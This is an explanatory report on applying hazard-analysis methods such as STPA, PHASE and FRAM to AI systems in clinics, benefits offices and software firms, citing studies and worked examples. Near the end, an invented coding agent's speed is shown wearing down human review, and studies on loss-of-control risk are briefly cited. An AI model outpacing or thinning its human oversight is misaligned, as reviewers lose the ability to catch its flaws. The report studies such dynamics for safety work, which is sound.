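|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The dermatologist does not verify a result of "harmless" when the lesion is a melanoma | The records list a melanoma as harmless |
| Given, but inadequate | The dermatologist verifies the result using only the AI's heat map when the map leaves out the suspicious part of the lesion | The records list a melanoma as harmless |
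| Too early | The dermatologist verifies the result before the patient mentions that the lesion has been growing | The records list a melanoma as harmless |
| Too late | The dermatologist verifies the result after sending a patient with melanoma home | A patient with melanoma leaves without treatment or follow-up |
| Stopped too soon | The dermatologist stops after the first of two lesions when the second is a melanoma | The records list a melanoma as harmless |
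| Continued too long | The dermatologist keeps rechecking a clear case while a patient with a suspected melanoma waits | A patient with melanoma waits too long for a diagnosis |

Each example states the condition that makes the action unsafe. The words "when the lesion is a melanoma" are essential because skipping the check does no harm when the AI is right. The condition must also describe the actual situation. "When the dermatologist believes the lesion is harmless" would instead give a cause of the unsafe action, which belongs in step four.

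Leveson and Thomas don't allow an analyst to drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists, since analysts using STPA must assume the worst case, in which the safeguard fails. An analyst can't remove "the AI reports a melanoma as harmless" because a dermatologist will check it, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this rule is wise. Leveson and Thomas also say that their four categories of unsafe control action are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook an unsafe control action within a category.

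Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions. In one, the system gives an incorrect or misleading diagnosis, and in another, its explanation is incomplete or unclear. In three others, the clinician does not adequately review the output, accepts it without looking at the reasoning behind it, or disregards the AI's recommendations entirely. An analyst who models the clinician only as a barrier could easily miss the last of these.

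### Step four: loss scenarios and requirements

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for a controller to act unsafely. Applied to the dermatologist who doesn't verify a melanoma that the AI called harmless, they produce four different stories:

- The controller fails. The dermatologist falls ill during the clinic and nobody takes over the list.
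- The rule for deciding is inadequate. Clinic procedure requires a check only when the AI's confidence is below 90%.
- Another controller gives an unsafe instruction. A manager tells staff to clear the backlog by approving results in batches.
- The process model is wrong. The dermatologist believes that this result is secure.

The analyst then asks where the wrong belief came from. Suppose the screen showed 97% confidence and a heat map of the pixels that influenced the AI. The map highlighted the centre of the lesion, which looked harmless. A second explanation method would have highlighted the ragged edge, but the software ran only one. The dermatologist read the screen correctly, but it didn't show the information that would have raised a doubt.

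The analyst can use this scenario to write a design requirement that the software must run a second explanation method and alert the dermatologist when the two explanations disagree. The clinic could adopt a stronger requirement that the software must hide its result until the dermatologist has recorded an independent judgment. The dermatologist would then be like the independent reviewer in the pharmacy example rather than the swayed one, but each patient would take more time.

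A hazard can also arise when the controller acts correctly. The dermatologist might overrule the AI and enter "melanoma", but the software might fail to save the change, leaving the AI's answer in the record. The software therefore needs to confirm the saved diagnosis, a requirement that an analyst looking only for human error would have no reason to write.

Step four depends heavily on the analyst's knowledge. In a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) argues that analysts without training in human factors may miss important hazards, partly because engineers tend to think that being human qualifies them to judge how people will behave. She developed scenario templates based on research into human behaviour and tried them on the American system for overseeing home diagnostic tests. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step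 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal structure for scenarios, intended to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps.

Requirements also vary in strength. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA and recommends that the system block release until staff complete quality control, a safeguard that works whether or not anyone is paying attention. For an operator who misses an unsafe robot movement because of automation bias, it recommends encouraging human oversight. This requirement is weaker because it relies on the operator whose attention has already lapsed, although the analysis also lists redundant sensors as protection.

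### Six guidelines and a test of explanations

Hagiwara and colleagues traced the 12 unsafe control actions in their diagnosis study to 22 loss scenarios and condensed the results into six guidelines. They ask designers to make explanations clear, show the system's status and confidence, let clinicians request more explanation, avoid encouraging too much or too little trust, keep different explanations consistent, and limit mental effort. They link each guideline to particular unsafe control actions and to a feature of a prototype screen. For example, the guideline on consistency addresses conflicting explanations, and the corresponding feature is an agreement score that shows the clinician how closely the explanation methods agree.

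This traceability is one of STPA's practical advantages. If a designer later wants to remove the agreement score to tidy the screen, the table shows which danger would return. However, an experienced interface designer could probably have written most of the guidelines without the analysis.

Hagiwara and colleagues tested whether disagreement between explanations could serve as a warning. They used 40 images of moles and melanomas and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Two of their explanation methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, produce heat maps. The researchers kept the pixels above a fixed threshold in each map and calculated the overlap:

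overlap = pixels marked in both maps ÷ pixels marked in at least one map

Identical maps score 1 and maps with nothing in common score 0. The other two methods, TCAV and SHAP, can estimate how much each visual concept contributed to the answer. For these, the researchers treated the two lists of contributions as vectors a and b and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

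This equals 1 when the lists give the concepts the same relative weights.

The heat maps had a mean overlap of only 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. The concept scores agreed better, with a mean similarity of 0.70, but the variance was 0.15 and some images scored below 0.50. Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a meaningful indicator of risk. They inspected the low-scoring images by hand and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns.

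The study's results give less support than that. Hagiwara and colleagues count agreement of 0.4 or less as low. Mean agreement was 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so at least four-fifths of the images must fall below 0.4, whatever the shape of the distribution. A warning based on the heat maps would appear for nearly every patient, and clinicians would soon learn to dismiss it. In the study's example, an overlap of 0.363 prompts a clinician to look again at an unusual mole that the AI confidently calls melanoma. But 0.363 is almost three times the average, so by this measure the methods agreed unusually well on that image.

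The validation also did not check whether the AI was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed, as a useful warning would require. No clinician took part. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that several methods can agree on a wrong answer, that disagreement doesn't prove an error, and that they still have to test the screen with users. They also warn that clinicians may rely on the prototype's summaries, which a language model writes, without reading the explanations underneath. A further round of STPA could examine that danger. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes a procedure that also uses a language model to support the analyst and that restarts the analysis whenever the control structure changes.

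### From a hazard to a test: the AI Clinician

An older study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), shows more directly how a hazard can become a test of a model. It examined the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The AI Clinician learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the decisions that earn the most reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and negative if the patient had died.

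Festor and colleagues used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) rather than STPA. AMLAS links hazards in the whole system to safety requirements for the learned component. They drew on expert opinion and published research to define four situations in which a dose was probably far too low or far too high. They then counted how often clinicians had made each of these dosing decisions in 984,269 recorded data points.

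| Hazardous decision | Data points where it could occur | Clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation | 661 | 356 (54%) |
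| The maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated a lot of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Each description is defined numerically. In the first, "low blood pressure" means a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg, and "almost no fluid" means 20 millilitres an hour or less. A computer can therefore run the AI on the same records and count how often the AI recommends the same thing.

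The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three of the situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Overall, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI 20,079 and the retrained AI 18,929. The retrained version thus made 12% fewer than the clinicians. (The clinicians' four counts add up to exactly 1,000 more than their reported total. Decisions that fit two situations could explain the gap, and so could a slip in addition.)

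The retrained program seemed to lose little in quality. Measured by its own rewards, its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates came from old records and depend on how the researchers defined the rewards, so they don't show that patients would have done better.

The safety figures should also be interpreted carefully. Where clinicians made a "hazardous" decision more than half the time, the definition may have included some sensible decisions. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have done so deliberately. The retrained AI was also tested on the same four definitions used to set its penalties, so its improvement shows that the training worked but provides little evidence about other dangers.

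STPA's categories make some of those dangers easier to see. In the first and third situations, the AI withholds a treatment, and the other two involve an excessive dose. None involves a vasopressor that is started too late or stopped too soon. An analyst who checked "give vasopressor" against each STPA category would have had to consider both, and could have written thresholds for them too.

Festor and colleagues regarded the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept and their own tests as necessary but not sufficient. Two of them, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, later worked with Verrill and others on *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*. The paper applies a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, to an AI that helps diagnose cancer. Other researchers have since adapted STPA to programs that learn the way the AI Clinician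 did.

### When nobody can read the process model

In step four, the analyst asks what the controller believed and why. For the spacecraft, an engineer can find the stored value that recorded a touchdown and trace it to the vibrating legs. Most image-reading AI uses a neural network, a type of program containing millions of numbers that training has adjusted together. An analyst can't point to one of those numbers as the belief that a lesion is harmless.

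The opacity of a neural network affects some parts of STPA much more than others. An analyst can write the unsafe control action "The AI reports 'harmless' when the lesion is a melanoma", and the constraint that forbids it, without knowing how the network works, because it describes only an action and the lesion's actual condition. But the analyst cannot explain why the action occurs, and the same unsafe control action can have causes that need different remedies. If the AI misses melanomas on dark skin, the remedy is better data if its training images contained few of them, or a different camera if the clinic's camera distorts colour.

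STPA has always dealt with controllers whose beliefs nobody can read, because some of them are people. Leveson and Thomas treat a person's mental model as a process model and analyse it in the same way. A neural network is comparable up to a point, but an analyst can ask a dermatologist what she was thinking, look up what her training covered, and predict some of her mistakes from those of her colleagues. The equivalent evidence for a network is much weaker.

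Another option is to change the method. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that STPA's steps map clearly onto the components of a traditional system but must be reinterpreted when a neural network has learned how to act. It treats unsafe behaviour as something that can emerge from the learned policy as a whole.

Explanation methods are meant to show the process model itself. If they reliably showed what the network relied on, the analyst could finish the scenario in the usual way. The overlap of 0.13 in the diagnosis study is a reason for caution, because two methods that usually highlight different parts of the same image can't both give a complete account of what the network relied on.

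Testing a model's behaviour, as Festor and colleagues did, avoids the need to examine its inner workings. This is probably the most dependable of these responses, but it covers only conditions that someone thought to define and that occur often enough to test. Their third situation arose at only 661 of nearly a million data points. Some analysts instead study the people who make the model, whose decisions are easier to examine. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), the main controller is the data scientist or development team. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) allows both teams and AI agents to be controllers.

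A readable process model would not remove every danger. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an unsafe control action can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. In the torn aorta case, inspecting the AI's process model of heads would not have revealed the patient waiting with a chest scan.

### When an update leaves the diagram unchanged

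Suppose the vendor of the skin clinic's AI retrains it on new images. The AI still proposes a diagnosis and the dermatologist still decides, so the control structure diagram stays the same. But the new version misses a rare type of melanoma that the old one caught, and the dermatologist's trust in the AI is based on two years of using the old version.

The problem is older than machine learning. Leveson calls it asynchronous evolution when one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in the others. The guidance software on the Ariane 5 rocket kept assumptions that suited Ariane 4, which flew a different path. Engineers designed the safety controls of early pacemakers for adults who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting them in children. Retraining a model can make such mismatches more frequent and harder to notice, because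 the vendor may not know which behaviour has changed.

One response is to require the system to detect the change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies a mismatch between safeguards and what a deployed model can actually do as a hazard. Its constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. In the skin clinic, the software might withhold the AI's advice on rare lesions until the new version has passed a test on them. The constraint is useful only if someone measures what each new version does, so the analyst has to add those measurements to the diagram as feedback and name who receives them.

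An STPA can also continue after the system goes into use. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a hospital team studied equipment that lets staff adapt a cancer patient's radiation plan during treatment. None of the seven analysts had used that treatment before, and the hospital had not yet begun to offer it. They continued the STPA through the first year of treatments and used what they learned from treating patients. If they had finished before the first patient, they would have based the analysis largely on how they imagined the work.

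*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and a vendor may issue updates faster than a clinic can assemble a team to repeat the whole analysis. Checking each update against the list of unsafe control actions takes less work. Each entry about the AI gives an action and the actual condition under which it is unsafe, so the clinic can collect images that meet the condition, such as biopsy-confirmed melanomas, and run every new version on them before it is used with patients. For entries about the dermatologist, the clinic would have to run a test with planted errors after each update, like the one that suits the pharmacy.

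## Including developers, buyers and regulators in the analysis

A clinic can test each new version of its AI only if the vendor announces the update and lets the clinic postpone it. That depends on the contract a manager signed and on any rules a regulator has made. An analyst using STPA can add the vendor, the manager and the regulator to the control structure as controllers, then ask what each controller can change and how it learns what happened next.

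### Where feedback stops in a benefits office

In an imagined city, the benefits office has bought a program that scores each claim for fraud risk. A caseworker reviews high-scoring claims and can stop a payment. A manager runs the office. A software company built the program and retrains it every year, and a data protection regulator can order the city to stop using the program.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it needs | Where the feedback stops |
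|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Whether a payment stops | Which of the stopped claims were honest | Appeal rulings go to the legal department |
| Office manager | Staffing, targets and the rule for overruling a score | How many honest claimants lost money, and what happened to them | The monthly report counts only the money saved |
| Software company | The training data and the score that triggers a flag | Which flags were wrong, and for which claimants | The office reports every stopped payment as fraud |
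| Regulator | Whether the city may use the program, and on what conditions | Error rates, complaints and notice of updates | Only claimants who know about the program complain about it |

Suppose a program flags claims as fraud, and caseworkers stop 600 payments in a year as a result. Of the claimants, 200 appeal and 120 win. If the rulings are right, between 120 and 520 honest claimants lost their payments, because the 400 who did not appeal may have been guilty or may have given up on the paperwork. The manager tells the city council that the program caught 600 frauds. The company then retrains the program on all 600 cases as examples of fraud, so the next year it flags more claims that resemble the honest ones.

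The software company is hard to place in the diagram. The office can cancel the contract, which suggests placing the office above the company. But the company chooses the score that triggers a flag, and the office may be unable to see or change it. In TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm*, Roel Dobbe, a researcher at the university, says government officials have very limited control over how a design protects safety and justice. The analyst could draw the office and the company side by side, with control actions running both ways and the regulator above them.

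A regulator that relies on complaints may learn of few violations. *Safety in Context* (2025), the National Academies' record of a June 2024 workshop session in the United States, includes an example from Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society. New York City offered businesses a chatbot that explained the laws they had to follow. Some of its answers were wrong and put the rights of employees and renters at risk. To protect themselves, the people affected had to know which law a business was breaking and file a complaint.

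### Dobbe's argument for system safety

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI developers and policymakers should adopt the lessons of system safety, the field in which Leveson developed STAMP. He thinks AI safety research has focused too much on the model and its objective, and too little on the people and institutions around it. He takes seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Three of them repeat her arguments against relying on reliable components, reliable software and event-chain models. She traces nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The other four lessons are that probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk, that operator error is a product of the operator's working environment, that systems tend to move towards higher risk in ways that organisations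 can detect or prevent, and that blame makes it harder to learn from an accident.

Predictive policing shows why Dobbe wants a wide boundary. Developers may correct a crime prediction model for bias, but police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. If the developers retrain the model on those arrests, the bias can return. A fairness test of the model alone would not reveal this feedback loop, which resembles the one in the benefits office.

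His main public-sector example comes from the Netherlands. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a government instrument that used statistical risk profiles to look for benefit and tax fraud. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt, and some had to sell their homes.

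Dobbe finds that the system in the childcare case met only one of Leveson's four conditions for control, the ability to act, because its output informed decisions about families. It used illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguard against making one. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled how a wrong classification affects a family's finances and health. They could then have written a constraint against unjustified accusations and given families a proper way to contest them.

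He also recommends Leveson's principles for designing shared control, including acting in small steps that leave time for feedback. To do this, the imagined office could ask a claimant for documents before reducing a payment, and stop the payment only after a reply or a second check.

Dobbe claims that designers would "naturally" have identified the hazards if their model had included the human side. This is easier to believe in hindsight. An agency could satisfy all four conditions and still ruin families if it had recovering money as its only goal, a way to act, feedback about payments and a good model of fraud. The conditions help only if someone has already listed harm to families as a loss.

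For the higher levels, Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems. Their purpose is to change the design, the constraints or the division of responsibility, whereas the feedback a caseworker uses informs daily decisions. Each can fail, because people may behave differently when they expect an audit, investigators may stop at a single root cause, and staff may not report problems if nobody follows up or if they fear someone will use the report against them. Dobbe suggests non-punitive audits that cover every level, including the people affected. In the benefits office, such an audit would contact some of the 400 claimants who never appealed.

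*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2026) examines a fraud detection model that a major Dutch city formerly used. It identifies five types of hazard that could have followed the model's introduction and considers whether explanations of the model's output would have helped with each. In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe combine system safety with an analysis of the actors involved, because many earlier efforts dealt with one technology, process or organisation at a time.

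### What practitioners thought in 2022

The people who assess AI inside companies would have to do much of this analysis. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 of them about their views of STPA and the older FMEA. The participants were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers from six companies. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and most lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained each method in roughly five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

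Four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes, but participants still described weak incentives and unclear responsibility. Product teams earned credit for launches, which a review could delay. One manager did not know whether the research team or the product managers should check a dataset that several products depended on. A research scientist said it was very difficult to "get people to write down a model of the entire system", which is what STPA's second step requires.

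Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. Many already knew something like FMEA, but they noticed that it offers no systematic way to consider how people interact with the AI. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses. STPA also does not require the likelihood scores that FMEA does. One researcher said such scores are difficult to assign because nobody can tell whether some harms are 10% or 90% likely.

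A product manager thought the methods were so far from existing engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to adopt them. Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

The study is good evidence that these practitioners wanted more structure, but weak evidence that STPA would provide it. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and they were reacting to a five-minute introduction. The interviews also left too little time for useful comments on loss scenarios, the hardest part of STPA. Rismani and colleagues present the results as first impressions, mainly from people who worked at large companies and lived in North America. Practice seems to have changed slowly after that. In 2024 Jeroen Delfos, who studied machine learning in the public sector, said in TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning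 systems safer* that system safety tools were still not commonly used in AI.

### PHASE, an adaptation of STPA

Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon then developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they present in *From Silos to Systems*. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes how the analyst interprets each one.

In the first step, the analyst considers traditional safety losses such as death, performance losses such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and social losses such as injustice or loss of privacy. The analyst also draws boundaries around processes, such as preparing data or using the output, instead of around the model. Developers can choose the data and the design, but they have little control over what the model learns from them.

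In the second step, a component's role can change with the workplace. If a hospital lets doctors ignore an AI's alarm, the alarm is feedback to the doctor. If the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the AI goes above the doctor in the diagram and the alarm becomes a control action. In practice, then, whether an AI's advice counts as control depends on whether workers are free to ignore it. In the benefits office, the analyst would have to find out what happens to a caseworker who overrules a high score.

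In the third step, PHASE groups unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and coordination failures between teams. In the fourth, it adds loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the AI can do faster than the safeguards change. These scenarios closely resemble the asynchronous evolution that Leveson described in rockets and pacemakers, although Rismani, Dobbe and Moon call them unique to AI.

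They worked on three systems and drew three boundaries for each, which produced nine control diagrams.

| System | Type of AI | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, at a Dutch hospital | Linear regression | 33 unsafe control actions across data preparation, model development and clinical use |
| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes, a Canadian research project | Reinforcement learning | 17 unsafe control actions in the device itself, where the patient has no direct way to correct the pump |
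| Pictures for planning a video | Text-to-image model | 47 unsafe control actions across data preparation, product integration and use by a filmmaker |

The image model is the clearest reason to include the developer. Preparing the training data accounted for 22 of its 47 unsafe control actions, and many of these involved two teams in the same company. For example, the ethics team might deliver its requirements late because it had too many reviews. The product team would then filter the data using old settings, which could leave harmful images in the dataset or remove too many pictures of some groups. An engineer who tested only the finished model might find the bad images without learning that an overloaded review team had contributed to them.

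PHASE also helps an analyst trace responsibility. If a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a misleading alarm, the analyst can ask whether the data lacked similar babies, whether the developers trained the model badly, or whether the doctor misunderstood the alarm. More than one of these can be true, and the diagram shows who could correct each problem.

The evidence for PHASE is still limited. One researcher led all three analyses, with help from co-authors and outside experts. The guideline grew out of these cases, so they cannot test it independently. For the image model, the analysts used the original STPA steps without adapting them to find social and ethical risks, which suggests that ordinary STPA can already find many of the problems. Students on a graduate course tried the guideline, but their feedback served mainly to improve it. Like STPA, PHASE describes relationships as control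 and feedback, which fits poorly when colleagues reach a decision together.

The boundaries in the three cases did not explicitly include governance inside or outside the company. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon expect PHASE to work at those levels because other analysts have used STPA to study governance. However, the cases provide little evidence about the benefits that the table lists for regulators.

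### When people disagree about the loss

Everyone involved in aviation agrees that a crash is a loss, but people may disagree about whether a risk score is unfair or a generated image is degrading. A strict filter protects some people from humiliating images but also blocks artists whose work deals with the same subjects.

The benefits office could face a dispute that more data will not settle. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claimants each, and the office has overpaid 100 claimants in the northern district and 20 in the southern one. In both districts, the program flags 80% of the overpaid claimants and 10% of the others.

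| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Other claimants flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% |

The software company could call the program fair because its error rates are the same in both districts. A resident of the south could call it unfair because six out of seven people flagged there have done nothing wrong, compared with about half in the north. As long as overpayment is more common in one district and the program flags some innocent people, it cannot have both equal error rates and the same share of correct flags in each district. An analyst could write a constraint for either view, but STPA provides no basis for choosing between them.

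PHASE makes the choice of losses visible, so anyone can see what the list leaves out and object. Analysts using it identify the stakeholders and their values, consult published lists of algorithmic harms, check the law and, where possible, involve the communities affected.

The guideline's example concerns COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It lists four losses: Northpointe's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. The list includes the defendant's freedom only as part of "justice" and omits future victims of people the program wrongly rated as safe. A defendant or a crime victim would probably have written a different list.

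Nobody has yet shown how to settle such a disagreement. *From Silos to Systems* says stakeholders need to reach consensus but gives no rule for cases where they cannot. Dobbe warns that system safety methods can reinforce existing power relationships, and he wants vulnerable people to have a say. Their input would improve the list of losses, but somebody must still decide whose losses take priority. Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA and FMEA cannot determine whether a technology is good for society. An analysis might slightly improve the safety of a program that classifies people by gender, but it would not answer the objection that no program should do this.

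### When the AI has no fixed use

The practitioners in the 2022 study also asked how STPA could work for a system with many possible uses, such as a large language model. The analyst can't say which states are hazardous without knowing what the system is for. A false statement is harmless in a novel but may be dangerous in a medical record.

PHASE analyses a particular use of a system. For the image model, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon considered a filmmaker who uses it to plan a video for a client, because they judged "use of the demo" too vague a boundary. One hazard was that the video spreads false and harmful information. Within this boundary, people can control the hazard through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. The analysts examined the training data and the product's filters separately, because the developer controls those whatever the customer does.

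This works for one use at a time. Suppose the benefits office adopts a general-purpense language model to summarise claims. A summary leaves out a hospital stay that explains why a claimant missed an appointment, and the caseworker stops the payment. The office could not have foreseen this from the filmmaker's analysis. It doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know about the benefits claims. If twenty cities have the same problem, each may see only a few odd cases, and the developer will notice the pattern only if the cities report them.

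Dobbe goes further, arguing that large language models are unsafe by design because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. His argument is stronger against releasing a model for every purpose than against a specific use. The office could require every summary to include all medical evidence, test the model on old claims and keep the full file in front of the caseworker. It would have to repeat the test for any new task. Even a system with a narrow purpose can fail when its setting changes. At the National Academies session, Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave the example of Cruise, which expanded to San Francisco without training its self-driving cars enough on articulated buses.

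### What buyers need

This approach leaves much of the work to the organisations that buy AI, and several speakers at the National Academies session doubted that these buyers were ready for it. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University said that many organisations cannot afford to build their own tools and will have to buy them. Cummings called maintenance a major and often overlooked risk. She proposed a chief AI officer for every organisation that develops or adopts AI that could cause harm. David Bates of Harvard University named Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, as a leader in cataloguing its AI and planning how to monitor it. An analyst with such a catalogue would at least know which systems to include.

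Buyers can also lose the people who can notice a problem. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described a study in which fewer workers had the experience to judge when and how to intervene as more of the work was automated. In another of her examples, the data scientists who worked most closely with users had less authority than the rest of their team and had to compromise on practices they considered important. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding staff for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. If the benefits office gave a bonus to teams with few successful appeals, caseworkers might discourage claimants from appealing, and the manager would see better figures even though the decisions had not improved.

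These opinions and examples come from invited speakers, so they indicate what a buyer should look for but not how common the problems are. Nguyen questioned whether organisations should always adopt AI, since a solution without it may work better. She also suggested using AI to approve people for services automatically instead of rejecting them. In the benefits office, the program could approve simple claims and leave the rest to caseworkers. Its mistakes would more often cost the city money than deprive an honest claimant of rent, as long as caseworkers did not treat every claim left to them as suspicious.

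## Tracing everyday variation in work with FRAM

The benefits office's procedure might tell the caseworker to read the whole file and then confirm or overrule the score. On a busy Monday, the caseworker may read whole files only for the largest payments and skim the rest. Safety researchers use "work-as-imagined" for the job as procedures describe it and "work-as-done" for the job as people carry it out. An analyst who has seen only the procedure will wrongly assume that the caseworker reads every file in full.

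McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, compared the two at a British animal hospital where staff give drugs by infusion, often using a pump that delivers the drug gradually into a vein. The hospital had online dose calculators, pumps with preset dose limits and a double-checking procedure, yet medication errors continued. Its written procedures set out seven tasks in a row. McMillan surveyed the staff, received 45 usable responses from a workforce of about 100, and drew a model of the work with 43 connected activities. (The abstract gives 45.)

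Staff reported they often could not use the calculator, print the infusion sheet or complete the double-check as designed, especially out of hours, in emergencies or when few colleagues were available. They decided case by case which safeguards to shorten or leave out. Some felt working quickly was safer because a critically ill animal got its drug sooner. McMillan concluded that the procedures were incomplete rather than wrong. The proposed changes included a single-sheet dose calculator for emergencies and a double-check with clearly defined parts. A manager who had looked only at error reports might have ordered everyone to follow the existing double-check, which staff found unworkable on some shifts.

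A survey is weaker evidence of work-as-done than observation, because staff may describe what they think the hospital expects. McMillan acknowledges this. Nobody has yet tested whether the changes reduce errors.

McMillan used FRAM, the method Hollnagel developed from his view that success and failure have the same origin. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel point out that people judge an adjustment in hindsight, seeing it as correct if the result was acceptable and as an error if it was not. An analyst using FRAM therefore studies ordinary days as well as the day of an accident.

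### Functions, aspects and couplings

A FRAM model consists of functions, which are the activities needed to produce an outcome. The analyst describes each function using up to six aspects. The table applies these aspects to one function, "review a code change", at an invented software company where an AI agent writes most of the code and a person must approve each change.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
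|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A developer submits a change that the agent wrote |
| Output | The result | An approval or a rejection |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The automated tests have passed |
| Resource | What the function uses | The reviewer's 400 minutes a day |
| Control | What regulates the function | The company's review checklist |
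| Time | Limits on when the function happens or how long it takes | Approved changes go live at 5 p.m. |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as a different aspect of the other, such as a precondition or a control. At the software company, the output of "run the tests" is a precondition for the review, and the output of "set review policy" is the checklist that controls it. Analysts draw each function as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner, and draw lines between the corners that are coupled. A line shows only a possible dependency. As *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* explains, couplings do not refer to any particular situation, so the analyst still has to work out which ones matter on a given day.

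The aspects are harder to apply than they look in the table. McMillan found it difficult to tell a precondition from a resource and doubted that the distinction always helped. The finished diagram was so messy that McMillan thought the tables of functions were easier to use. Sorting and analysing the data took about 40 hours. McMillan, who had no formal training in FRAM, also had to do considerable private study.

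*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) describes four steps. First, the analyst draws the functions. Second, the analyst asks how the output of each function varies. It may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Third, the analyst follows the couplings to see whether variation from one function grows, shrinks or stays the same in the next. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to manage the variation without removing all of it, since people need some freedom to adjust when conditions change.

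In the simplest version of the invented company, the reviewer has 400 minutes a day and the agent writes 40 changes, so each change gets ten minutes. When the agent writes 80, each gets five. The company's rule requires a person to review every change but sets no minimum time, so the shorter reviews still comply.

Other functions can vary in the same period. The agent works so quickly that developers give it shorter instructions to keep up, and a few more of its changes contain security flaws. The developers also check its work a little less carefully before submitting it. The figures below are invented.

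| | Quiet month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a day | 40 | 80 |
| Changes with a security flaw | 4 (10%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Flaws left after the developer's check | 2 (the developer misses 50%) | 6 (the developer misses 60%) |
| Reviewer's time for each change | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Flaws the reviewer approves | 0.4 (the reviewer misses 20%) | 2.4 (the reviewer misses 40%) |

Six times as many flaws reach the company's software, although the workload and each error rate have at most doubled. A manager who examined the work of the developer, the agent and the reviewer separately might find each acceptable.

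Hollnagel calls this functional resonance. Bracco and Ivaldi trace the metaphor to physics, where small pushes that match a swing's natural rhythm can build up a large movement. In the software company, the small variations reinforce one another because they all come from the agent's speed. Capping changes at 40 a day or adding a second reviewer would dampen the effect. A reviewer who insisted on ten minutes for each change would also dampen it, but the backlog would grow by 40 changes a day, and somebody would probably soon ask the reviewer to hurry.

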